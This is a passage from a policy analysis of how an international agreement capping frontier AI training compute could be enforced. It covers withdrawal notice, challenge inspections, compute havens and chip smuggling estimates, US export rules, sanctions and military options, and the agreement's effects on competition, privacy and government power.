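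A host might also withdraw from the agreement legally. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its covered clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier datacenter so far took about that long. A party could then leave in time to respond to an outside rival that had started building. A four-month period is reasonable for the departing party, but it gives the remaining parties less time to prepare. If the departing host kept 100,000 H100s and trained illegally throughout the notice period, it could perform about 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as the largest known runs. The chips should therefore leave the country, or stop working, before the notice expires.

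### When the government helps its own company

A host state could also secretly tell its regulator to ignore an illegal run, perhaps because it owns the datacenter or wants the model for its army. Belfield's design is especially vulnerable because the national regulator does most of the checking. MIRI's resident inspectors would help at declared sites but not at a secret one.

A government that suspects another of hiding a datacenter can request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a particular place at short notice, whether or not the host has declared it. If they find a secret datacenter, they don't have to reconstruct what anyone trained there, because the undeclared cluster is itself a violation. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could supply the address. MIRI's draft would have parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because the government they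 accuse may control the local police.

Under MIRI's draft, a two-member council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. This is a serious flaw because either member, the United States or China, could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours. If MIRI's council used that rule, both countries would have to object to stop an inspection.

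Chemical inspectors also have procedures for protecting the host's secrets, and some would suit a datacenter. The host may cover sensitive equipment, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that nothing illegal is underneath. It can also let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings to enter. Inspectors could likewise pick 300 servers at random in a hall with 12,500 eight-chip servers. If 1% of the servers were running an undeclared job, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

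Other chemical inspection rules would defeat the purpose in a datacenter. They allow the host to log off its computers before inspectors enter, which could erase the evidence. A datacenter's host should have to leave the chips running or save the contents of their memory under inspectors' supervision. Chemical inspectors can also check lorries leaving a site but not people or private cars, which could carry out a finished model on a portable drive. MIRI's draft allows searches of people as well as vehicles during the 24-hour wait. Inspectors would also need to monitor the network cables, because the host could use them to send the model elsewhere.

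MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country each year would let inspectors follow up good tips but not search a large country. Governments may hesitate to request even one. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". No government had made one in the convention's first 23 years, even after a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. Requesting an inspection means publicly accusing another state, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI authority could partly avoid this problem by choosing several of the 20 sites at random each year, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

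## Compute havens in states outside the agreement

Inspections and shutdown orders work only in states that have agreed to them. A compute haven is a state outside the agreement where covered clusters can operate without a licence or run approval. None exists yet because no such agreement has been made. The best available evidence on how one might form comes from the trade in AI chips that American law is meant to keep out of China.

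### Three kinds of haven

Some governments might stay outside the agreement because they want a frontier model of their own, perhaps for their armed forces. Others might want to make money by renting chips to foreigners who can't get approval at home. Still others might have no AI policy and too few officials to notice what a foreign company has installed in a warehouse.

Pressure doesn't affect all states outside the agreement in the same way. The parties can deter the customers of a state that rents out chips, but that has no effect on a state building a model for its army. A government that doesn't monitor its datacenters may welcome trained inspectors and the money to pay them.

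### Tax havens and flags of convenience

A company can shift profits to a tax haven by moving a patent there on paper. Shipowners similarly register vessels in countries with low fees and light supervision, a practice known as flying a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, and landlocked Mongolia also has a ship registry.

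A company can move profits to a tax haven by filing papers, but a compute haven needs physical chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s fills 12,500 servers, which weigh about 1,600 tonnes and need roughly 140 megawatts. The chips are also scarce, which limits how many clients a compute haven can serve. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between six and 59 for each type of controlled nuclear equipment.

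Shipping also suggests a remedy. After the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Owners could still register ships in Liberia, but they had to use European ports to deliver cargo to Europe. A compute haven's customers would likewise need chips, spare parts and buyers for the finished model from states in the agreement.

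Tax havens do harm roughly in proportion to the money that passes through them, and governments tolerate much of it. But Scher and colleagues think a single training run in a compute haven could be catastrophic. They point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, usually considered a success, didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. Developers in a haven can also send a finished model abroad over the internet without moving any chips.

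### The argument that havens defeat a cap

The case against a cap can be put as three premises:

1. A state outside the agreement can get enough chips, power and skilled staff for a dangerous run.
2. Developers would take their runs there.
3. What they gain outlasts any penalty the parties can impose.

If all three conditions hold, the cap restrains only people willing to obey it. For a state with its own engineers, the first and third are enough.

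### Can an outsider get enough chips?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated how much AI compute had been smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second about 700,000.

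That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, partly because Epoch AI assumed that around a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a figure influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Also, about 111,000 of the 282,000 come from one disputed case. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, and an NVIDIA audit in late 2025 couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. If that is right, the alleged total falls to about 171,000, a possibility Epoch AI's model allows for.

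Other evidence suggests that many chips are smuggled to China, but the number is uncertain. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated the total for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, enough to buy around 430 H100s. The scale of the shipments remained unknown even after NVIDIA's chief executive testified to Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

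MIRI's agreement should let fewer chips through, because it would track chips from the factory and make every party register its existing clusters. If it let through only a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate, that would still be 6,600 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, these would pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days, but they would need nearly five years to match the largest training runs so far.

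The chips premise is probably true if a run just above the cap is dangerous, and much weaker if danger starts at the current frontier. Better training methods would shrink the difference. So would growth in supply, because a constant rate of leakage would let more chips through each year. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and a 1% leak from that supply would be 20,000 H100-equivalents.

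Power is a problem only for larger clusters. The 6,600 chips would draw no more than many factories do, but a hundred thousand chips would stand out in a small country. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received $2.5 billion of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Thailand's datacenters have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Anyone who compared the orders with the power supply could have suspected the servers were going elsewhere.

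Skilled staff are scarce at the frontier, but dozens of existing models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so the knowledge needed for a training run near the cap is already widespread.

### Would developers go there?

Chinese companies already do a great deal of their AI computing abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 NVIDIA B200 chips, equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s, through a Japanese cloud company. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new datacenter capacity for five to seven years.

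King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide and that Chinese companies probably rent around 670,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered about the same number to China. Its figures also imply about 1.2 million from legal imports and Chinese factories, which would bring China's total, including rented chips, to roughly 2.5 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing.

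These figures show that computing jobs cross borders easily. The engineers can stay at home, and the customer doesn't have to own any chips. However, the rentals Carnegie describes were legal, so the companies risked little. A developer from a country in MIRI's agreement would commit an offence by starting an unapproved run abroad. It would also need a different host if Japan and Malaysia joined, as they might well do, because their datacenters would then need licences too.

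Heim and Egan (2023) warned in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that if the United States alone restricted cloud access, customers might go to less regulated countries and cloud companies might move abroad. This is a serious objection to a cap adopted by one country, but it has much less force against an agreement that covers most of the world's datacenters, because customers and companies would have fewer places to go.

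### American rules in December 2026

The table lists the main American measures on chip sales and remote access.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 sales policy | Allows limited sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China, with a 25% charge | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department require licences for remote access | Passed the House in January; apparently not the Senate |
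| S. 4456 | Tightens licences for chip sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Introduced 30 April; apparently still in committee |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced 26 June |
| Commerce Department rule | Requires licences for chips in datacenters that provide significant computing to Chinese-owned companies | In force since 19 November |

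The H200 policy's 50% cap would allow about 900,000 H200s into China, according to a CNAS estimate in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. But Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 had arrived by November.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (S. 4456, 2026), sponsored by six senators from both parties, would cover any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, wherever the chips were going. It would cancel existing licences and prohibit sales of chips at least a third faster than an H100. But the bill has no general rule on renting chips, so it would not stop a Singaporean company from buying chips for a Malaysian datacenter and renting them to Alibaba. "Trusted" American companies could export without some of the usual licences if they kept ownership of the chips, checked their customers and kept most of their computing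 power in the United States.

Two congressmen introduced the Cloud Security Act to close the rental loophole, which was still open (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). In August, two senators followed with four bills on export controls, foreign espionage and tracking China's AI capacity (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026).

The November rule does part of what the Remote Access Security Act would do, by placing the condition on the chips instead of the rental. Tencent's contract is for more than 40 times the rule's limit, and datacenters already above that limit have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Their customers may then accept less computing, turn to Chinese chips or find a host that ignores the rule, and their response will test the haven argument better than anything so far.

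### Would the gain outlast the penalties?

A private company would train in a haven mostly to make money, and most of that money is in countries that would probably join the agreement. The parties could ban the sale of models trained in havens and prosecute companies that knowingly used them. This would be hard to enforce, because customers can't easily tell where a model was trained, and the developer might use it only internally. Even so, a company would lose a lot if it couldn't advertise its best product or employ people in California.

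A government that wants a model for its army or spies doesn't need customers. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept building them through two decades of sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer and colleagues, counts about a third of 204 cases as at least partly successful. Robert Pape had re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition counted as successes, and accepted only five.

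Even sanctions that work usually take years to take effect. The 35,000 H100-equivalents in Tencent's contract could perform 10^26 FLOP in 66 days, so penalties imposed after a training run begins would mostly come too late to stop it. Either the threat of sanctions has to deter the run, or the parties to the agreement have to keep the chips out of non-member states.

### Measures against states outside

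MIRI's draft agreement would deny non-parties both chips and the equipment to make them. Denying equipment has the more lasting effect, because a factory can keep producing new chips as old ones wear out. Even transfers of equipment between parties would need the approval of both the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build factories and then leave.

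The draft covers more than AI chips. It would require authorization to sell non-parties any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. This would put great pressure on a government to join, but most of the burden would fall on its citizens.

Cutting off repairs and software support would disable a cluster only slowly. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in the chips' memory. Even if every one of those faults had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. Software already installed would keep working, and an operator would miss technical help most when setting up a new type of chip.

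**Applying home-country law abroad.** MIRI's draft forbids parties to assist banned research by funding, hosting or supervising it, so a party could prosecute its own citizens and companies for work in a haven. In a close precedent, the US Commerce Department barred Americans in October 2022 from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. Such a law would deter engineers who hope to go home, but it wouldn't affect the haven's own citizens, and the haven could refuse to extradite anyone.

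To keep customers away from havens, parties could forbid their companies to rent chips there, even for legal work. A state that hosted chips for profit would then lose most of its market. It is less clear whether parties should also stop renting their own chips to people in havens. MIRI's draft allows this because inspectors monitor the chips, but it mentions a ban as an option. Heim and Egan favor renting because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip. Renting also removes one legitimate reason for a non-party to own a cluster, since its hospitals could run existing models on monitored chips elsewhere.

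**Disrupting a project.** As a last resort, MIRI's draft would allow states to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on a project, seizing its chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, states should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publish its target and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

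These limits are weaker than they sound, because a single party may attack on evidence it considers credible and the governing council reviews the attack only afterwards. The United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

### Sovereignty, escalation and fairness

A treaty normally doesn't bind states that haven't accepted it. Scher and colleagues argue that preventing superintelligence in such states is still self-defence, because it would threaten everyone wherever it was built. Many international lawyers would reject this, because the UN Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

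The reply is most persuasive for a run far larger than that of any existing model. It is unconvincing for a run just above 10^24 FLOP, because anyone can download models trained with more compute. Refusing to sell chips to a state that allows such a run is defensible, but bombing the state is not. Outsiders can't see the size of a run, so they would have to judge by the size of the cluster. They might reserve force for sites with enough chips to pass the current frontier within months.

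An attack can also strengthen the programme it is meant to stop. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concluded that the raid led Iraq to begin a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite more recent attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents, but say that precedent shows only that a measure is possible, not that it will work. Military action against a haven with nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than the training run.

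Poorer states have a separate complaint, which is that the cap would preserve other countries' lead. India has long called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons. MIRI's cap is fairer on paper because it applies to everyone, but American and Chinese companies trained their largest models before it existed and would keep using them, while a country that had never trained one would be limited to 10^24 FLOP. The promised access to chips and models answers part of this complaint. But a government that found the promise inadequate and stayed out would also risk losing access to ordinary computer chips, which would leave a poor country little choice but to join.

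### If the United States or China stays outside

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Denying chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement would mostly fail if the United States were one of them. Most AI chips are already in the United States, and most are designed by American companies. Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold new chips and chipmaking machines, but the existing stock would be enough to pass the current frontier many times over.

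China would be in a weaker position, but it could still match the largest training runs so far in about 41 days with a tenth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates it has access to. Cutting off its access to rented chips would reduce that total, but other countries can't repossess chips already in China.

China's own factories would also keep adding to the stock of AI chips, though how quickly is disputed. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. It estimates that 20,000 a month would be enough to make millions of processors for Huawei's AI chips. But these chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese manufacturers are short of.

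According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, export controls on equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers can still train on these chips at extra cost. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that with no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing as China in 2026.

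A 31-to-one lead in compute matters much less under a fixed cap than in a race, because the trailing side may still have enough chips to exceed the cap. If the United States adds around 20 million H100-equivalents this year, one thirty-first of that is about 650,000, enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP in under an hour.

Denying China access to American chips may even speed up Chinese production by guaranteeing Huawei customers. Heim and Egan gave this as one reason not to ban cloud access outright, and S. 4456 would order a study of whether access to American chips makes China less likely to build its own. After four years of controls, some of this effect has surely happened already.

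If China stayed outside the agreement, it could also sell chips to other havens, so the parties would achieve little by refusing to supply a small state. If China joined, inspectors would monitor SMIC's factories as well as Taiwan's, and most small havens would have nowhere to buy a large cluster.

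## Effects on competition, privacy and state power

If enough states joined for the cap to hold, developers would have almost nowhere else to train. Every large AI job would need a licensed operator and an official's approval, and both the operator and the official would keep records of it. Critics worry that such regimes would entrench the biggest companies, expose customers' affairs and give governments a way to punish opponents, and all of these worries become more serious as enforcement improves.

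### Licence costs and large companies

Many licensing costs are about the same for a small datacenter as for a large one. Suppose each facility needs eight security and compliance staff paid $250,000 each, or $2 million a year in total, and rents out all its H100s at $2 an hour each.

| H100s in the facility | Yearly rent | Staff cost as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $420,000 | 476% |
| 1,000 | $17.5 million | 11% |
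| 10,000 | $175 million | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | $1.75 billion | 0.1% |

The operator with 1,000 chips would have to raise its prices by about a ninth, while the one with 100,000 would hardly notice.

A few companies already dominate the cloud market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with 26% going to Amazon, 19% to Microsoft and 16% to Google. These figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. The three companies' combined share fell by one point over the year, and newcomers such as SpaceX, CoreWeave and Anthropic now have 2–3% each.

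The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. The cloud market scores about 1,360, below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. If licensing drove out all but the three largest companies and they kept their relative sizes, the score would rise to about 3,500. The AI chip market is already at that level. NVIDIA supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and that share alone adds about 3,600 points.

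Nobody has measured the effect of datacenter licensing, but the EU's data protection law of 2018 offers a rough comparison. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018. A small datacenter that closed because it couldn't afford a licence would be harder to bring back.

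An authority could avoid much of this by charging operators per chip and paying for the monitoring itself. But at the fee of $10 per H100-equivalent considered earlier, paying eight staff at a 1,000-chip site would take the fees from 200,000 chips. Small sites would probably get occasional visits instead, which would make cheating easier there.

### Existing models and new competitors

The cap would also protect companies that trained their best models before it took effect. A newcomer could use only 1/500 of the computation used in the largest runs so far. If training became ten times more efficient each year, newcomers could match those models in about 2.7 years. But MIRI's agreement restricts the research that would let them catch up, and the more it slows that research, the longer the current leaders would stay ahead.

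Supporters can reply that the cap makes it much cheaper to compete in training new models. Chips for the largest legal run would rent for about $1.1 million, compared with roughly $556 million for a frontier run. That would help companies building specialized products, but anyone selling a general chatbot would still have to compete with better models trained before the cap. Governments could require the owners of those models to sell access to everyone on equal terms. Inspectors would then have to watch for customers using the models' outputs to train new models.

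Raising the thresholds would be the most direct way to help small organisations. If the minimum for a covered cluster rose from 16 H100s to 160, a hospital with three servers would not need a licence. If approval began at 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^22, a university could spend about $110,000 on chips for one run without applying. But higher thresholds would also weaken enforcement. A hidden cluster of 160 H100s running at half their peak speed could pass MIRI's cap in about 21 weeks. Inspectors would also no longer review any legal update to an existing model, because approval would begin at 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the agreement bans post-training.

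A government could provide public computing without changing the thresholds. For $17.5 million a year, it could rent 1,000 H100s for universities, enough each year for about 1,600 runs of 10^22 FLOP or 16 at the cap. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit. But the government would need outside inspectors, because checking its own datacenter would be a conflict of interest similar to that of a developer that runs its own.

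Startups would gain more from a rule that operators must serve every customer with a valid permit at published prices, much as telephone companies must. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have their own AI divisions, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so operators are sometimes their customers' rivals. The rule would stop Google from turning away a competitor to protect Gemini. But operators could no longer refuse a customer on a vague suspicion, and the authority would lose the protection that such refusals now give.

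### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so that anyone can run or modify them. Most modifications would need no approval. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a company could train it on 24 billion tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP.

Duties that continue after release are a bigger problem for these developers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A company cannot shut down copies running on other people's computers. If every licence required the ability to shut a model down, developers could no longer publish powerful models, and customers would have to rent them from companies that kept theirs private.

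The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act creates a similar difficulty. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and anyone can try to modify a model once its developer publishes it.

An authority could instead test each model trained under the cap before publication and then end the developer's duties. Small cloud companies would benefit too, because they could offer the model without permission from a larger rival. But nobody could recall the model if the testers missed something. That risk is tolerable under MIRI's low cap, since people can already download models trained with more computation, but it would be much harder to accept for a new frontier model.

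### What the records would reveal

Operators can carry out the workload check without reading customers' code or data, which addresses the simplest privacy objection. But someone must still know who the customers are, and the authority must examine runs that need approval.

| Information | Operator | Supervising authority | Rival operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, owners, payment details | Its own customers' | For reported jobs | None |
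| Size and dates of jobs | Its own customers' | All reported jobs | None |
| Code and training data | Not needed | For runs requiring approval | None |
| Trained models | Stores them without opening them | Copies on request | None |

The last column assumes that the authority keeps the shared ledger. Even then, Google would know when a rival renting its chips planned to start a large run, so a licence should bar the staff who handle bookings from sharing booking details with Google's own developers.

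A ledger designed to catch training runs split into smaller jobs could cover many people. Seferis and Fist suggested flagging jobs at a hundredth of the legal threshold. A hundredth of MIRI's approval threshold is 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $110 in chip rental, so a student's project could put the student's name in a government database. Raising the level to 10^21 FLOP would exclude jobs costing less than about $1,100, but someone could then hide a 10^22 FLOP run by splitting it into just over ten pieces instead of a hundred.

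The records would be valuable to outsiders. Investors who saw that a training run's total computing use was close to its approved limit would know that the company was about to finish a model. The American customer-check proposal of 2024 also covered foreign developers' security breaches, and hackers who obtained those records would learn which companies had weak defences. If a hospital trained a model on patients' notes, inspectors sampling the data might read private medical records.

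Governments have failed to keep similar records secret. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and its partners published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports that banks had filed with FinCEN. Under MIRI's agreement, the US and Chinese governments would both receive information from the technical body, so both would have to protect it.

Allison and Triolo expected the 2024 American proposal to remind Europeans of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that makes it easier for American courts to get data stored abroad. They also thought the proposal could help privacy activists challenge data transfers between the EU and the United States. Europe's highest court had already treated ownership records as a serious privacy matter in November 2022, when it struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners.

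American customers have limited constitutional protection for records that companies hold about them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their banks' records. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that generally requires federal agencies to notify customers before getting those records. A licensing law could require similar notice to datacenter customers, with a delay when notice would warn a suspect.

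The most useful protection would be to separate owners' identities from their compute totals. National authorities would hold the names and give each owner a code, while the international ledger would contain only codes, FLOP and dates. The ledger's staff could ask for a name when a total triggered an alarm. If a national authority took two days to answer, however, a customer running 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed could perform another 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly the whole cap. The authority would therefore need the power to pause a suspicious job before it knew whose job it was.

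### Power over developers

An official who can refuse to approve a training run can stop a company from making its next product. A government could approve its allies' applications within a week and delay an opposition newspaper's by repeatedly asking for more documents. If it could also switch off datacenters, it could shut down AI services during an election. Even without being threatened, developers might stay quiet about politics because they would soon need another permit.

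Governments have tried to use other licences against their critics. On a White House tape from September 1972, President Richard Nixon said *The Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of Nixon's associates challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept the licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that the defence cost more than $1 million. Shutdown powers have a worse record. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

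Vague rules make favouritism easier. The September 2026 bill would prohibit systems that can "greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, only once and never defines it. It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" is arguable, so a department could apply the ban to Anthropic but not to a company it preferred.

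Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI industry, is a more sympathetic critic of the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He supports an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, but he thinks the bill is naive about measuring AI's abilities and leaves room for authoritarians "to play games with the rules". For example, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index but trails it on software engineering, so an official could use the first measure to stop OpenAI or the second to stop Anthropic.

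Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would allow more capable systems if developers proved to an independent authority that they had "sufficient" control. This avoids a permanent ban but gives officials even more discretion, since they would decide what was sufficient. A FLOP limit is cruder but leaves less room for interpretation.

Congress may also remove states as a competing authority over AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to override state AI laws while giving the federal government power to block models.

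### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralized datacenters, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that having no agreement would be worse. In that case, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of it. Those people might hold power permanently.

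The reply compares two risks, so it depends on how likely each one is. If a reader sees a 20% chance that unregulated AI would put a few people in permanent control, and thinks the regime would halve that chance, the regime reduces the risk by ten percentage points. That would justify accepting a 5% chance that licensing creates an equally bad dictatorship. If the reader puts the original chance at 1%, the reduction is only half a point, which is too small to justify the same 5% risk.

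MIRI's argument also has an internal tension. A few people could rule through a superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon know how to build one that does. They consider human extinction the greater danger. That could justify accepting some risk of government abuse, but this reasoning again assumes that superintelligence is coming.

This reply gives little reassurance to readers who expect AI to remain an ordinary, if powerful, technology. Governments can already use AI models for surveillance and propaganda, and the agreement would let them continue in fewer, registered datacenters. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once they had created a globally monitored project to develop AI. Whoever controlled that project could gain the power that MIRI fears private actors would hold.

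### Limits on the authority

To reduce abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. Some arrangements protect against favouritism but make suppression easier. For example, if an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve a run, neither government can secretly approve one for a friend, but either can block a critic's run on its own.

Refusals therefore need their own review. A panel of judges with technical advisers could have 14 days to confirm or overturn each refusal, and the training run would be on hold until the panel decided. The judges would need to be independent of both governments, and an international authority would need to accept their rulings, since such authorities often have immunity in national courts. This review could weaken enforcement, because the panel might approve a run that the inspector was right to distrust.

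A narrow law would list the grounds for refusing a training run, such as exceeding a FLOP cap, using an unapproved method or having poor security, and apply the same thresholds to every applicant. An official could lower the cap after a breakthrough, but not for just one company. If a run looked dangerous for a reason nobody had anticipated, the authority would have to either approve it or change the rule and halt similar runs too.

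Publishing refusals and waiting times would help outsiders spot favouritism. If allies of the government waited nine days for approval and its critics waited 60, journalists could ask why. But publishing detailed reasons for decisions would also show anyone trying to evade the rules what inspectors look for, so the authority could publish the statistics immediately and the technical details a year later.

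Shutdown orders need tighter limits because they can affect hospitals and newspapers as well as developers. An order could name particular jobs and expire after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it. A 10,000-chip job that a judge wrongly allowed to resume could pass MIRI's cap in about 56 hours, so the authority would need a quick appeal before the job restarted.
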